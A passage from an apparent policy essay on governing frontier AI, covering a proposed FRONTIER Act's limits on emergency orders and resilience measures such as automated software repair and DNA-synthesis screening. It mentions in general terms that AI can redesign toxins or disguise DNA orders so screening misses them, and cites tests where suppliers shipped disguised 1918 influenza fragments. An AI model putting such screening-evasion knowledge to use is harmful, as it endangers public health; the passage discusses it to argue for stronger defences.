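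The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, which weakens its time limits. Under a 1976 law, national emergencies in the United States end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by requiring a new written finding, based on current facts, for every renewal and letting the developer challenge each one in court. Congress could also require its own approval after, say, two renewals.

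The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way, the developer could sue. This is the bill's most direct response to the informal licensing of the summer. But an official could give a different reason, such as export policy, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one. A company that wanted government contracts might also comply with a request like the one OpenAI received in June instead of suing.

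Another weakness is that the Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary, who licenses the verifiers and advises on emergency orders. Other under secretaries of commerce need Senate approval. An Under Secretary who owed the job to one politician would find it hard to tell that politician that a rival's model was safe.

These limits give up some protection against misuse. The Secretary couldn't restrict a model merely because it might become dangerous if someone later connected it to better tools. The provisional order still allows fast action in an emergency, but it works only while the developer controls the model. An order against the open-weight lab would bind the lab and anyone who knowingly acted with it, but not strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

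### Protecting the targets instead

Some measures against misuse make attacks harder to carry out without placing requirements on AI developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations adapt. Resilience has an advantage for competition because patching a server helps it resist attack whichever model the attacker uses, and doesn't require startups to prove anything to a regulator.

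Slow adaptation is also a problem for defenders. A hospital may take months to approve an update to its equipment, while a criminal can try a new model without anyone's permission. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adapt slowly, governments will have to fund and organise resilience well before an attack.

**Faster software repair** is the best candidate. The NCSC found that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw this autumn. AI can do part of the repair work. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. People still have to check and install the repairs. If checking each one took $5,000 of a maintainer's time, checking repairs for the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic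 expected to confirm in open-source code would cost about $20 million, a fifth of what it offered Glasswing partners in usage credits.

Funding can't secure every system quickly. Some factories and hospitals run equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists, and the only remedy may be to replace it or disconnect it from the internet. This can take years, often longer than the adaptation buffer that selective access provides.

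**DNA-synthesis screening** protects against biological attacks by controlling access to physical material. An AI model may explain how to build a virus, but a novice would still need the DNA. Before a company makes DNA to order, it compares the sequence with a list of dangerous organisms and checks the customer. Several of the largest suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to do this voluntarily.

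Voluntary screening has serious gaps. In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI can also help disguise an order. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. The updated software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

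Compulsory screening of DNA orders would move the cost from AI developers to DNA suppliers, and it could entrench the largest suppliers. A supplier with $1 million in sales can't employ the specialists that a supplier with $1 billion can. Nonprofit groups already offer free screening software, which removes part of this disadvantage. Someone still has to investigate suspicious orders, and a government office could do that for small suppliers.

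Some attacks spread faster than any defence, and more money may not remove this limit on resilience. An epidemic that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week passes 100 million in 20 weeks. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in the United States arrived 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record. Better masks and ventilation can slow an epidemic before a vaccine arrives, but a country would have to install or stockpile them in advance. Few software attacks are this hard to contain, and an engineer can often disconnect a network within minutes.

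For biological weapons, the case is strong for combining resilience measures, such as DNA screening, with a narrow control on the most dangerous models. If, for example, the control stops half of would-be attackers and screening independently stops four-fifths of the rest, one attacker in ten gets through. If somebody then publishes an equally capable model with open weights, the control no longer stops anyone, but screening still stops four-fifths of attackers, so one in five gets through.
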